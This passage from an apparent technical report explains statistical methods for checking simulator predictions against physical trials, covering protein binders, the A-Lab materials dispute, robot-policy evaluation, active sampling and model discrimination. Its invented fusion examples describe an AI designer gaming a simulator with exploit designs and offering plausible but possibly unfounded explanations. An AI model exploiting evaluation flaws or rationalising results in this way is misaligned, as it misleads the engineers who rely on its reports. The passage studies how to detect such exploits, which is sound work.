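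Most of the designs had failed. Shanehsazzadeh counts 391 confirmed binders among 3,532 designs (11 per cent) in a version of this dataset covering 13 targets. Overath and colleagues found that the best single predictor was ipSAE, a score of the network AlphaFold 3's confidence in how it places the two proteins against each other where they meet. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE, an older, commonly used score. Average precision measures how well a score ranks binders near the top of a list. It is 1 if every binder ranks above every failure, and close to the overall share of binders if the order is random. Adding measures of the contact surface, such as how closely the two shapes fit, improved the predictions further, although they worked better for some targets than for others.

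This analysis used finished experiments, so it could compare many scores and report the ones that did best. A score chosen this way should then be tested on designs and targets that played no part in choosing it. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023) gives this reason for testing filters on new targets, where nobody knows in advance which filter will work. It tested about 80,000 designs, some chosen with physics-based filters and some with a neural network.

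Anthropic tested its own ranking score in a similar way. A combination of three networks reached an average precision of about 0.65 on the older dataset and 0.52 on the new designs, where a random order would score 0.31. The 0.65 and 0.52 are not directly comparable, because the models had already used these networks to discard weak candidates, which made the remaining designs harder to rank. Seven other networks that had played no part in the ranking did slightly better on the new designs, at 0.57.

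Researchers could not have told from the scores which targets nearly every design would fail to bind. No design bound to MBP, and only three of 90 bound to BBF-14. The median scores for these two targets were between 0.68 and 0.70, only slightly below the 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound. A few trials on each target would have shown the difference. At VEGF-A's success rate of 60 per cent, the chance that five randomly chosen designs all fail is about 1 per cent.

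Success rates from different projects are hard to compare, because they depend on the target, the designers and the definition of success. In the Bits to Binders competition, every team designed proteins for the same target, a molecule on human immune cells. A design succeeded if it made engineered immune cells multiply, which requires more than binding. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports 707 successes among the 12,000 entries, or 6 per cent, but the rates for individual teams ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 per cent. According to *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), computed scores are also hard to compare across studies, because researchers calculate and apply them in different ways.

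The preprint *Beyond Structure and Affinity* argues that scores based on structure do not reliably predict which designs will succeed. This is compatible with the results from Overath and colleagues, because a score can greatly improve the odds and still be wrong about many individual designs. In Anthropic's test, even the first-ranked designs failed about half the time.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

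A held-back trial also depends on reading the measurements correctly. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix and heat powders, and AI to plan the experiments and interpret the results. Its targets come from databases of calculated crystal structures. The calculations predict that a compound is stable if no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

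The A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter from a powder in a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software then adjusts a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. But different crystals can produce very similar patterns.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. Their main objection was that the calculations give each element its own positions in the crystal, while many real compounds are disordered, meaning that two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixture of their chloride salts. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

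An ordered crystal may produce extra peaks that its disordered form lacks, but X-rays may not distinguish the two if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues also found that the automated fitting was often poor. They argue that researchers should claim a new material only if the pattern agrees with the target and they have tried and failed to explain it with known compounds, including leftover ingredients.

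Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The journal later published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, which explains that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The team also reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected total is 36 successes out of 57.

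The correction concedes the critics' point about novelty, but the two sides still disagree about some of the identifications. The corrected paper states that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success. Szymanski and colleagues say that in the 36 confirmed cases, the measured pattern fits satisfactorily only if the model includes the target. Leeman and colleagues had found that known compounds explained many of the patterns better. The dispute is therefore partly about what the measurements show and partly about a pass rule that readers understood differently from the A-Lab's team.

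The rule for counting successes can change a success rate severalfold. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 metallic and related compounds that at least one database listed as stable or nearly stable. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Their results can also be scored under looser rules.

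| What counts as a success | Successes out of 34 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted ordered structure, in a compound not reported before | 3 | 9% |
| Predicted ordered structure, whether or not already known | 6 | 18% |
| Predicted structure or a disordered version of it | 16 | 47% |

The last rule is close to the A-Lab's. Even the strictest count depends on which prediction the team records. One of the three new compounds, GdPt₂Ge, formed the structure predicted by one database, but not the one predicted by the database the team had chosen it from. A team that had recorded only the source database's prediction would have counted two successes.

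Success in one chemical family is also a poor guide to success in another. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project on a family that chemists understood well, in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. In a project on sulphides and selenides, none of 15 formed, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate for similar candidates is below about 18 per cent.

A separate model, which estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's composition alone, could have made many of the trials unnecessary. None of the 17 targets with an estimated chance above 20 per cent formed the predicted structure, while six of the other 17 did. But the 20 per cent cut-off comes from these same results, so it needs a test on new compounds before anyone relies on it.

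## Correcting simulated averages with paired trials

A team that wants to know how well a design performs on average can get more out of its simulations by pairing some of its physical trials with simulations of the same design under the same conditions. These are called paired trials. Running more simulations does not tighten the limits that a held-back test puts on a design's failure rate, because that test uses the simulator only to make predictions.

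Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current name. They developed it for predictions from machine-learning models, but it works with any simulator. For averages, it is the same as a method that survey statisticians call the difference estimator. The team averages many simulations, then adds the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials:

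estimate = mean of *f* over *N* simulations + mean of (*Y* − *f*) over *n* paired trials

where *Y* is the measured result of a physical trial, *f* is the simulated result for given conditions, *n* is the number of paired trials and *N* is the number of additional simulations.

Suppose a simulated robot succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 randomly drawn conditions. The team draws 20 more conditions and runs each one both in the simulator and on the real robot. The simulated robot succeeds in 15 (0.75) and the real one in 12 (0.60). The average difference is −0.15, so the estimate of the real robot's overall success rate is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The real trials alone would have given 0.60. The corrected estimate is higher because the simulated robot also did worse in these 20 conditions than in the other 1,000, which suggests that they were harder than usual.

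The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is. If the simulator scored every condition 0.1 too high, the error would raise the simulated average by 0.1 and lower the correction by the same amount. But a bad simulator can make the estimate less precise. Its variance is

Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*

where Var is the variance of a quantity from one condition to another. More simulations shrink the second term, but only more paired trials shrink the first. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate.

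In the example, the width of the interval depends on how often the two robots agree. If they agree in 17 of the 20 conditions and only the simulated robot succeeds in the other three, the estimate is 0.65 ± 0.16, while the real trials alone give 0.60 ± 0.22. If they agree in only 11 conditions, and the simulated robot alone succeeds in six and the real robot alone in three, the averages are the same, so the estimate is still 0.65. But the interval grows to ± 0.30, so the team would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator and using only the real trials.

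### How good the simulator has to be

The variance of the differences depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results:

Var(*Y* − *f*) = Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2ρ × sd(*Y*) × sd(*f*)

where sd is the standard deviation. If *Y* and *f* have the same variance σ², this becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). Physical trials alone give an estimate with variance σ²/*n*. With so many simulations that the second term is negligible, the correction therefore helps only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, which means a correlation above 0.5.

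A team with a weaker simulator can apply only part of the correction. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the simulator's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = mean of *Y* over the paired trials + λ × (mean of *f* over the *N* simulations − mean of *f* over the paired trials)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the simulator out. With unlimited simulations, the variance is [Var(*Y*) − 2λCov(*Y*, *f*) + λ²Var(*f*)]/*n*, where Cov is the covariance. This is smallest when λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*)/Var(*f*), and it then equals (1 − ρ²)Var(*Y*)/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between *Y* and *f*. The best weight therefore removes a fraction ρ² of the variance.

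The table compares the two versions, assuming equal variances and unlimited simulations. A variance of 1 is what physical trials alone would give.

| Correlation | Variance, plain correction | Variance, best weight | Unpaired physical trials as precise as 20 paired ones, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 39 |
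| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 105 |

With the best weight, the simulator never makes the estimate worse, and *PPI++* says its intervals "always improve" on those from measurements alone. But the team has to estimate the weight, and the proof assumes it has many trials. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with *n* trials and normally distributed results, the weighted estimate beats physical trials alone only when the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2). That is 0.24 for 20 trials, 0.35 for ten and 0.58 for five. A fusion team with five shots would therefore need a higher correlation for the weighted version than the 0.5 that the plain correction requires.

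Choosing the weight from the same trials also slightly biases the estimate and tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues analyse a remedy called cross-fitting, in which each half of the trials sets the weight for the other half. This removes the bias but raises the required correlation for 20 trials to 0.35. A team could instead set the weight in advance using results from an earlier project, since any weight chosen without looking at the new trials leaves the estimate unbiased.

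Simulation researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. They call *f* a control variate, which is a quantity with a known average that is correlated with the one they want to measure. In 1981, Lavenberg and Welch worked out how much estimating its weight reduces precision, and their result for normally distributed data leads to the same threshold.

### SureSim and the robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used the plain correction to test a robot arm. Its method, SureSim, estimates a policy's average score over a range of objects and starting positions. The team tested two policies on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that the team had trained further on seven objects. A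 completed task scored 1, and a partial success, such as grasping the object but failing to release it in the right place, scored less.

To make the pairs, the researchers turned a photograph of each object into a 3D model and scaled it to the object's real size. They also matched the simulated arm, cameras, table and background to the laboratory. Because a policy that involves chance can behave differently on two runs from the same start, they gave the real and simulated runs the same random seed. Small shifts in an object's position can also change the outcome, so for each real starting position they simulated 20 positions within a square 2 centimetres wide and averaged the scores.

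The usual formula for a confidence interval can be unreliable with few trials. SureSim instead uses a betting procedure by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is valid for any number of trials if the scores have known upper and lower limits. The procedure tests each possible value of the average with an imaginary gambler, who bets that scores will tend to fall above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. The procedure rules out every value against which the gambler does so, and the remaining values form a 90 per cent confidence interval.

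Each test used 60 paired trials, drawn repeatedly from the full set of real runs to average out luck.

| Policy and conditions | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Saving in robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

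For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so a test without the simulator would have needed about 82 trials to match that width. Based on the variances alone, the expected saving in trials would be more than 40 per cent. The actual saving was probably smaller because the betting procedure has to allow for corrected scores that can range more widely than the real ones.

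In the third test, no version of SureSim beat robot trials alone. π₀ averaged 0.983 from the three easier positions, which left little variation to predict, and the simulator did not predict it. The differences varied twice as much as the real scores. The same policy and simulator had saved a fifth of the trials when the hard position was included, so a team can't carry over a correlation from one set of conditions to another.

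The extra simulations may also bias the estimate. They should use objects from the same population as the real trials, but no large collection of objects with matching 3D models exists. Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from an online library and removed types that had no counterpart in the real set. In simulation, π₀ averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. That difference lowers the estimate of its real score from 0.825 to about 0.78. If the library objects are just harder, the method has introduced an error that the confidence interval does not reflect.

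### A comparison with 300 real trials

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same estimator to a task in which a robot arm grasps an E-shaped block. They scanned the workspace with a mobile device to build the simulation. For each of two policies, they ran 1,000 simulations and three separate sets of 20 paired trials. They also ran each policy 300 times on the real robot to get a reliable figure for comparison.

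| Policy | 20 real trials alone (three sets) | Corrected estimates | 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π₀ | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The correction reduced the standard deviation across the three sets from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π₀.₅ and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π₀. It also reduced the largest error from 10 to 6 points for π₀.₅ and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π₀.

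At least part of this improvement was probably luck. Xu and colleagues report how often the real and simulated robots agreed in the 60 paired trials for each policy, and the counts imply correlations of only about 0.32 for π₀.₅ and 0.48 for π₀. At those correlations, the plain correction should make the estimates slightly less precise than real trials alone. The variance formula predicts a standard deviation of about 12 points with the correction and 10 with real trials alone for π₀.₅, and about 11 in both cases for π₀. Three sets are too few to measure a standard deviation well. For both policies, the average of the three corrected estimates was also no closer to the 300-trial result than the average of the uncorrected ones.

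### Simulated and real driving

Self-driving cars pose a similar problem, since real miles are more expensive than simulated ones. In 2025 Luo and colleagues proposed using simulations as a control variate for data logged from real driving. Badithela and colleagues tested that method on artificial data with a known average. Its intervals were sometimes narrower than SureSim's, but in most of those cases they also missed the true average more often than they should have. The method estimates both its weight and its variance from the few paired results, so it can rely too heavily on the simulator. Badithela and colleagues developed a competing method, but their result fits what Mani and colleagues found about weights chosen from few trials.

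In earlier work on driving, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) used importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight in the average. This makes rare crashes easier to study, but the accuracy of the result depends on the model of how often each situation arises on real roads.

### Aiming trials at doubtful cases

A team can use similar reweighting to choose physical trials. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each case a probability π of selection, which is higher where they expect the model to be less accurate. They then divide each measured difference by that probability:

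estimate = (1/*N*) × [sum of *f* over all *N* cases + sum of (*Y* − *f*)/π over the tested cases]

A case with a 1 in 5 chance of selection counts five times, because it also represents four similar cases that the team probably did not test. If every case has the same chance of selection, this weighting is essentially the plain correction.

In the earlier batch of 1,000 capsules, predictions were 6 MJ too high for the ten with a thin inner layer and 1 MJ too high for the other 990, so the true average error was 1.05 MJ. Suppose the team suspects the thin layer and tests two of those ten and three of the other 990, chosen at random from each group. The plain average of the five errors is 3 MJ, which is far too high. Reweighting corrects this by counting each tested thin-layer capsule five times and each tested ordinary one 330 times. The weighted errors add up to 60 + 990 = 1,050 MJ, and dividing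 by 1,000 capsules gives exactly 1.05 MJ. The team has also found the exploit, which five shots drawn at random from the whole batch would probably have missed.

Zrnic and Candès show that a team gets the most precise average by testing each case with a probability proportional to the size of the error it expects there. If the team followed this rule for the capsules and selected each one independently, it would be six times as likely to test a given thin-layer capsule as a given ordinary one. But there are so few thin-layer capsules that the team would still have only about a 25 per cent chance of testing any. A team that mainly wants to find exploits should test suspicious designs more often than this rule recommends.

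The method can fail badly when the team is confident about the wrong cases. If it gives a capsule a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and then draws it, that result counts 1,000 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor estimates of uncertainty can produce very noisy results and wide intervals. Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by mixing their rule with uniform sampling. With an equal mix of the two, no result can count more than twice what it would under uniform sampling alone. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) instead learn a smooth sampling rule that keeps the variance low.

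On survey, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès found that aiming measurements this way could reduce the number needed by over 80 per cent compared with using no model. But their main confidence intervals rely on large samples, so a handful of fusion shots would not be enough. Badithela and colleagues list aimed sampling as future work for robots. The team must also record each case's probability of selection before testing it. Testing only the cases where two simulators disagree most may find errors quickly, but reweighting cannot then recover the average because the remaining cases have no chance of selection.

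### Errors that an average hides

All these corrections require the team to draw its physical trials at random from the conditions it cares about. While NIF had to limit its laser to 1.9 MJ, paired shots could not have corrected predictions for 2.05 MJ. The design or policy must also stay fixed, as in a held-back test. If a team compares several designs and reports the best corrected average, the optimiser's curse makes that average too high.

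The simulator must stay fixed as well. Kadian and colleagues tuned Habitat on real runs. If they had reused those runs as paired trials, the differences between simulated and real results would probably have been smaller than in new conditions, and the correction would have been too small.

Even when a team meets all these requirements, errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. In SureSim's test of π₀ from four starting positions, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.825 on the real robot and 0.820 in the paired simulations. The differences in individual trials had a standard deviation of 0.30, which a comparison of the averages alone would have missed.

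A rare exploit is even harder to detect. Suppose a simulator is right except in 1 per cent of conditions, where it predicts success and the real robot breaks something. Twenty random paired trials have an 82 per cent chance of including none of those conditions. In that case, the team would find no difference between real and simulated results and make no correction. Its estimate of the average success rate would be only about one percentage point too high.

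The usual formula can make the interval too narrow. If all 20 pairs agree, the measured variance of the differences is zero, so with 1,000 simulations averaging 0.80, the formula gives an interval of about 0.775 to 0.825. Yet 20 pairs without a disagreement are compatible with disagreement in up to 14 per cent of conditions, so the real success rate could be as low as 0.66. SureSim's betting procedure avoids this false precision because it allows for large differences that have not yet appeared. But its interval is still for the average, and it doesn't identify the conditions in which the robot would fail.

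## Choosing trials where predictions disagree

A few random trials will usually miss a rare exploit. A team with two models can search for errors more directly by running a trial where the models' predictions differ, because at least one prediction must be wrong. Statisticians call this model discrimination. The models could be two independently written simulators, or two versions of one simulator with different assumptions about a process such as mixing in the fuel.

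In 1965 Hunter and Reiner proposed fitting two competing models to the existing data, then running the experiment where their predictions are furthest apart. Box and Hill offered an alternative in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (1967). They objected that the earlier rule ignored measurement noise and the uncertainty in each model's predictions, according to *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018).

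Suppose two fusion simulators are equally credible, and a team can fire only one shot to compare them. The team can test a capsule with a thick, medium or thin inner layer. Yields vary most for the thin layer, which is the hardest to make evenly.

| Inner layer | Simulator A | Simulator B | Standard deviation of result | Difference in standard deviations | Chance of favouring the wrong simulator |
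|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick | 4.0 MJ | 3.8 MJ | 0.4 MJ | 0.5 | 40% |
| Medium | 6.0 MJ | 4.5 MJ | 0.5 MJ | 3.0 | 7% |
| Thin | 8.0 MJ | 5.0 MJ | 2.0 MJ | 1.5 | 23% |

The last column assumes normally distributed noise and a team that favours whichever prediction is nearer the result. Hunter and Reiner's rule picks the thin layer, where the predictions are 3 MJ apart. The medium layer is a better choice because one medium-layer shot separates the simulators as well as four thin-layer shots. If the medium capsule yields 5.8 MJ, the result is about 27 times as probable under simulator A as under B, so even odds become 27 to 1 in favour of A.

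For two models and one measurement, Box and Hill's rule chooses the trial with the largest value of

*D* = *p*₁*p*₂ × [(*f*₁ − *f*₂)² × (1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²) + *s*₁²/*s*₂² + *s*₂²/*s*₁² − 2]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the current probabilities of the two models and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are their predictions. Each *s*² is the measurement variance plus the variance of that model's own prediction. In the example, *D* is 0.1 for the thick layer, 4.5 for the medium and 1.1 for the thin. But if both predictions for the medium capsule were themselves uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.2 MJ, the difference there would shrink from 3 standard deviations to about 1.2, and the thin layer would become the better choice.

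The team updates the probabilities after each trial and continues until one model is almost certain or the budget runs out. Olofsson and colleagues report that Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti criticised this method because they found that the same results taken in a different order can give different probabilities. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti preferred to test each model against the data and discard any that fitted badly, even if that left none. They also advised stopping when no available trial would make the models' predictions differ by clearly more than the noise.

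### When a rival model can adapt

A team can often refit a rival model to match a surprising result, so a difference that existed before the trial may disappear afterwards. Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with this in 1975 by planning a whole set of trials. Their T-criterion, as Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022) define it in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, is

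*T* = minimum over θ of the sum of *wᵢ* × [*f*₁(*xᵢ*) − *f*₂(*xᵢ*, θ)]²

Here *xᵢ* is a trial condition, *wᵢ* is the share of trials run under that condition, and θ is the rival model's adjustable parameters. The team treats the first model as true, fits the rival to it as closely as possible, and chooses the trials that leave the largest remaining difference between their predictions.

For example, suppose one simulator predicts that yield rises steadily from 3 to 5 MJ across the permitted range of layer thickness. The other predicts the same yield at every thickness, set by an adjustable constant. A single shot cannot distinguish them, because some value of the constant will match any result. With half the shots at each end of the range, the best constant is 4 MJ, which differs from the first simulator's predictions by 1 MJ at both ends, so *T* is 1. If the team instead split the shots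 between thicknesses 40 and 60 per cent of the way along the range, the difference would be only 0.2 MJ and *T* would be 0.04. The team would then need 25 times as many shots to distinguish the simulators equally well.

The plan depends on which model the team treats as true and on the parameters it gives that model. According to *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013), Atkinson and Fedorov recognised this and proposed versions of the plan that average over the possible parameters or prepare for the worst case.

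### Expected information gain

With many models, or with a continuous unknown such as the opacity of iron, the team can choose the trial with the highest expected information gain. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. The gain from a trial ξ is

EIG(ξ) = E[log *p*(*y* | θ, ξ) − log *p*(*y* | ξ)]

where *y* is the result and θ is the unknown, which may be a parameter or simply which model is right. The first probability is for the result given the true θ, and the second is for the same result averaged over every θ the team considers possible. E is the average over possible values of θ and the results they would produce. A team can estimate it by simulating many such results.

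With base-2 logarithms, the gain is measured in bits, and learning for certain which of two equally likely simulators is right is a gain of one bit. In the capsule example, the expected gain is 0.04 bits from the thick layer, 0.76 from the medium and 0.32 from the thin. The thin capsule's yield is the hardest of the three to predict, but most of that uncertainty comes from noise, which doesn't help show which simulator is right.

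A trial can also provide a lot of information that does not affect the decision. In *Conditional Neural Bayes Ratio Estimation for Experimental Design Optimisation*, Leeney, Gessey-Jones and colleagues (2026) instead maximise the chance of a decisive result. They simulated a radio experiment that looks for a faint signal from hydrogen in the early universe, and trained a neural network to estimate, for any instrument setting, how strongly the data would favour a signal over no signal. Turning the antenna changed the chance of detecting the signal in one night by about 20 percentage points. If the capsule team required a result at least 12 times as probable under the correct simulator as under the other, the medium layer would produce such a result 75 per cent of the time and the thin layer 18 per cent.

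### A robot that modelled its own body

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University used disagreement to choose the movements of a four-legged robot that started without a model of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured tilt. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. A search program finds 15 models of the body whose simulated tilts match the measurements so far.
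3. The program looks for a movement on which the 15 models' predictions differ most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program refits the models to all the data.
5. The last two steps repeat until the robot has made 16 movements.

The program then uses the most accurate model to design a way of walking. When the engineers removed part of a leg, the robot restarted the cycle from its best model and estimated the leg's new length.

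The engineers ran the algorithm 30 times and compared it with two methods that used random movements. All three used 16 movements and similar amounts of computing.

| | Random movements, fitted at the end | Random movements, refitted after each | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
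| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Luck could explain the difference in the first row, since there were only 30 runs of each method, but the differences in average error are much too large to be luck. Before the damage, refitting after each movement made little difference when the movements were random, so the benefit came from choosing the movements.

Runs whose models disagreed more tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.425. The relationship was weaker in work on genetic circuits, where the spread of an ensemble's predictions barely correlated with how far real circuits fell short.

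The robot walked forward, but not exactly as its model predicted. The engineers mainly blamed friction and unstable symmetrical postures, both hard to predict. The candidate models differed in how the robot's parts were arranged and sized, so disagreement among them was unlikely to expose an error in how they all simulated friction.

### Building inputs that separate two models

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) introduced a way to search for inputs that refute a model. The researchers hold one model's output fixed while they push a second model's output as high and as low as possible. This produces two inputs that the first model rates as equal and the second rates very differently. If people can easily tell the two inputs apart, the first model is wrong. The researchers then swap the models' roles and repeat the search.

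The simplest example compares two models of how much contrast people see between a square and a darker background. One model uses the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the starting image has a background of 20 and a square of 40. If the difference stays at 20, the ratio is highest, at 2, when the background is 10 and the square is 30, and lowest, at 0.25, when the background is 80 and the square is 100. The difference model predicts equal contrast in these two images, so it has failed if viewers see much more contrast in the first.

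Wang and Simoncelli then compared two measures of image quality: mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between pixels, and SSIM, which compares local structure. Five viewers judged 200 pairs of distorted images. At medium and high distortion, they could distinguish images with equal mean squared error much more easily than images with equal SSIM. This was evidence for SSIM, although one viewer was an author and the synthesised images exposed faults in both measures.

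An engineering team could use the same search to find designs that exploit the main simulator. The team would start from a design that the main simulator scores highly, then look for the variant that a second simulator scores lowest while the main simulator's score stays the same. This search uses no physical trials. The team would then build the variant. If it performs as badly as the second simulator predicts, the main simulator has a flaw that the design exploits. If it performs well, the second simulator is wrong.

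Wang and Simoncelli warn that the method can refute a model but cannot prove one correct, and that the inputs it creates may be highly unnatural. An engineering search could likewise produce a capsule that nobody can build. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) avoids artificial inputs by choosing, from a large existing collection, the images on which models disagree most. The engineering equivalent is to choose among designs the AI designer has proposed.

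### Testing a design's stated reasons

Comparing the performance an AI designer claims for its designs with an independent simulator's predictions can show which designs to test first. In the earlier batch of 1,000 capsules, a second simulator that models the thin layer's breakup would predict about 2 MJ for each of the ten gamed designs, while the main simulator predicts 8 MJ. The simulators would disagree most on those ten, so the first shot would test one of them and expose the exploit.

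An AI designer built on a language model can also explain why its design should work. A fusion shot can test that explanation along with the predicted yield, because instruments take several measurements during the shot. Suppose, in another invented example, that an AI designer claims a new inner layer will raise the yield from 3 to 5 MJ by keeping capsule material out of the hot fuel. Such material makes the fuel emit more X-rays per neutron, so that ratio should fall if the explanation is right. A physicist on the team suspects that the layer would instead work by making the implosion rounder. The simulated increase in yield may also be an error.

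| Measurement | Less mixing (stated reason) | Rounder implosion | No improvement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 5 MJ | 5 MJ | 3 MJ | 1 MJ |
| X-rays per neutron, relative to the old design | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Departure from a round shape | 12% | 4% | 12% | 3% |

The yield cannot distinguish the first two explanations. The X-ray ratio and the shape each separate them by 2.7 standard deviations, and the two measurements combined separate them by 3.8 if the measurement errors are independent.

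If the yield is high but the X-ray ratio has not fallen, the capsule may still be useful, but the team should not expect another change meant to reduce mixing to improve it again. A low yield with a lower X-ray ratio suggests that the layer reduced mixing but something else spoiled the shot, so the design may be worth repairing. If neither measurement improves, the simulated gain was probably an exploit.

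The AI designer has to give numerical predictions before the shot, since a vague explanation can fit almost any result. The team should also choose a few important measurements in advance, because even a correct explanation can fail some tests by chance. If it makes ten independent predictions, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing through bad luck, the chance that at least one fails is 40 per cent.

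Passing the test supports the physics in the explanation, but it doesn't show how the AI designer found the design. A language model can write a plausible explanation for a capsule design it found by trial and error. The measurements also need interpretation, so if the simulator and the X-ray analysis use the same wrong opacity values, the prediction and the measurement could agree even though both are wrong.

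### Errors that all the models share

Choosing trials by disagreement can perform worse than choosing at random when the models share an error. If the second simulator also leaves out the thin layer's breakup, both predict 8 MJ for those ten capsules, and the team will test them last. Five random shots would have a 5 per cent chance of including one of them. Independently written simulators can share an error, as several robot simulators did with sliding.

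A result can still reveal a shared error if the team checks whether any model fits it. Suppose the medium capsule in the first example yields only 2.5 MJ. This result is about 15 million times as probable under simulator B as under A, so Box and Hill's method would put B's probability close to 1. But the yield is four standard deviations below B's prediction, which would happen by chance only about once in 30,000 shots if B were correct. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti's test would therefore discard both simulators.

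Trials that would be most informative if a model were correct can make an incorrect model worse. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) divides a fitted model's average squared error into three parts. The first is the error of the best model of its type, which no choice of trials can reduce. The second comes from the difference between the fitted model and that best model. The third is an interaction between the first two, which can raise or lower the total.

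Suppose a team fits a straight line to a quantity that equals the square of the layer's thickness, with thickness scaled from 0 to 1. If the relationship were a straight line, trials at the two ends would estimate it most precisely. Here, those trials give a line that rises from 0 to 1, with an average squared error of 1/30, six times the 1/180 of the best possible line. The interaction is zero, so all the extra error comes from the second part. More trials at the ends would not help, but trials spread across the range would bring the fit close to the best line. A separate model of the discrepancy could also help if the team has trials away from the ends.

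Tang and colleagues propose a rule that selects trials by how informative and representative they are and how well they offset the model's error. In their experiments, it beat rules that considered only informativeness, only representativeness, or just those two.

Choosing trials by disagreement can also lead the team to test designs that nobody would use. Two simulators may differ most on extreme capsules, where neither has much supporting data and both give poor scores. The team can avoid this by considering only designs that at least one simulator scores well enough to build.

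### Active and random selection compared

Active learning, in which a model selects its own training data, has produced some large gains in simulation. Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested a system called ATLAS on artificial agents that learn from rewards. ATLAS fits several small neural networks to an agent's past choices, then designs a sequence of rewards for which the networks predict different behaviour. It needed a tenth to a fifth as many experiments as random selection to recover how the agents worked.

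The test suited the method because ATLAS's networks could represent the agents' real structure, whereas models of a physical system may not be able to represent its structure. Éltető and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random experiments did better than selected ones because the models guiding the selection were wrong.

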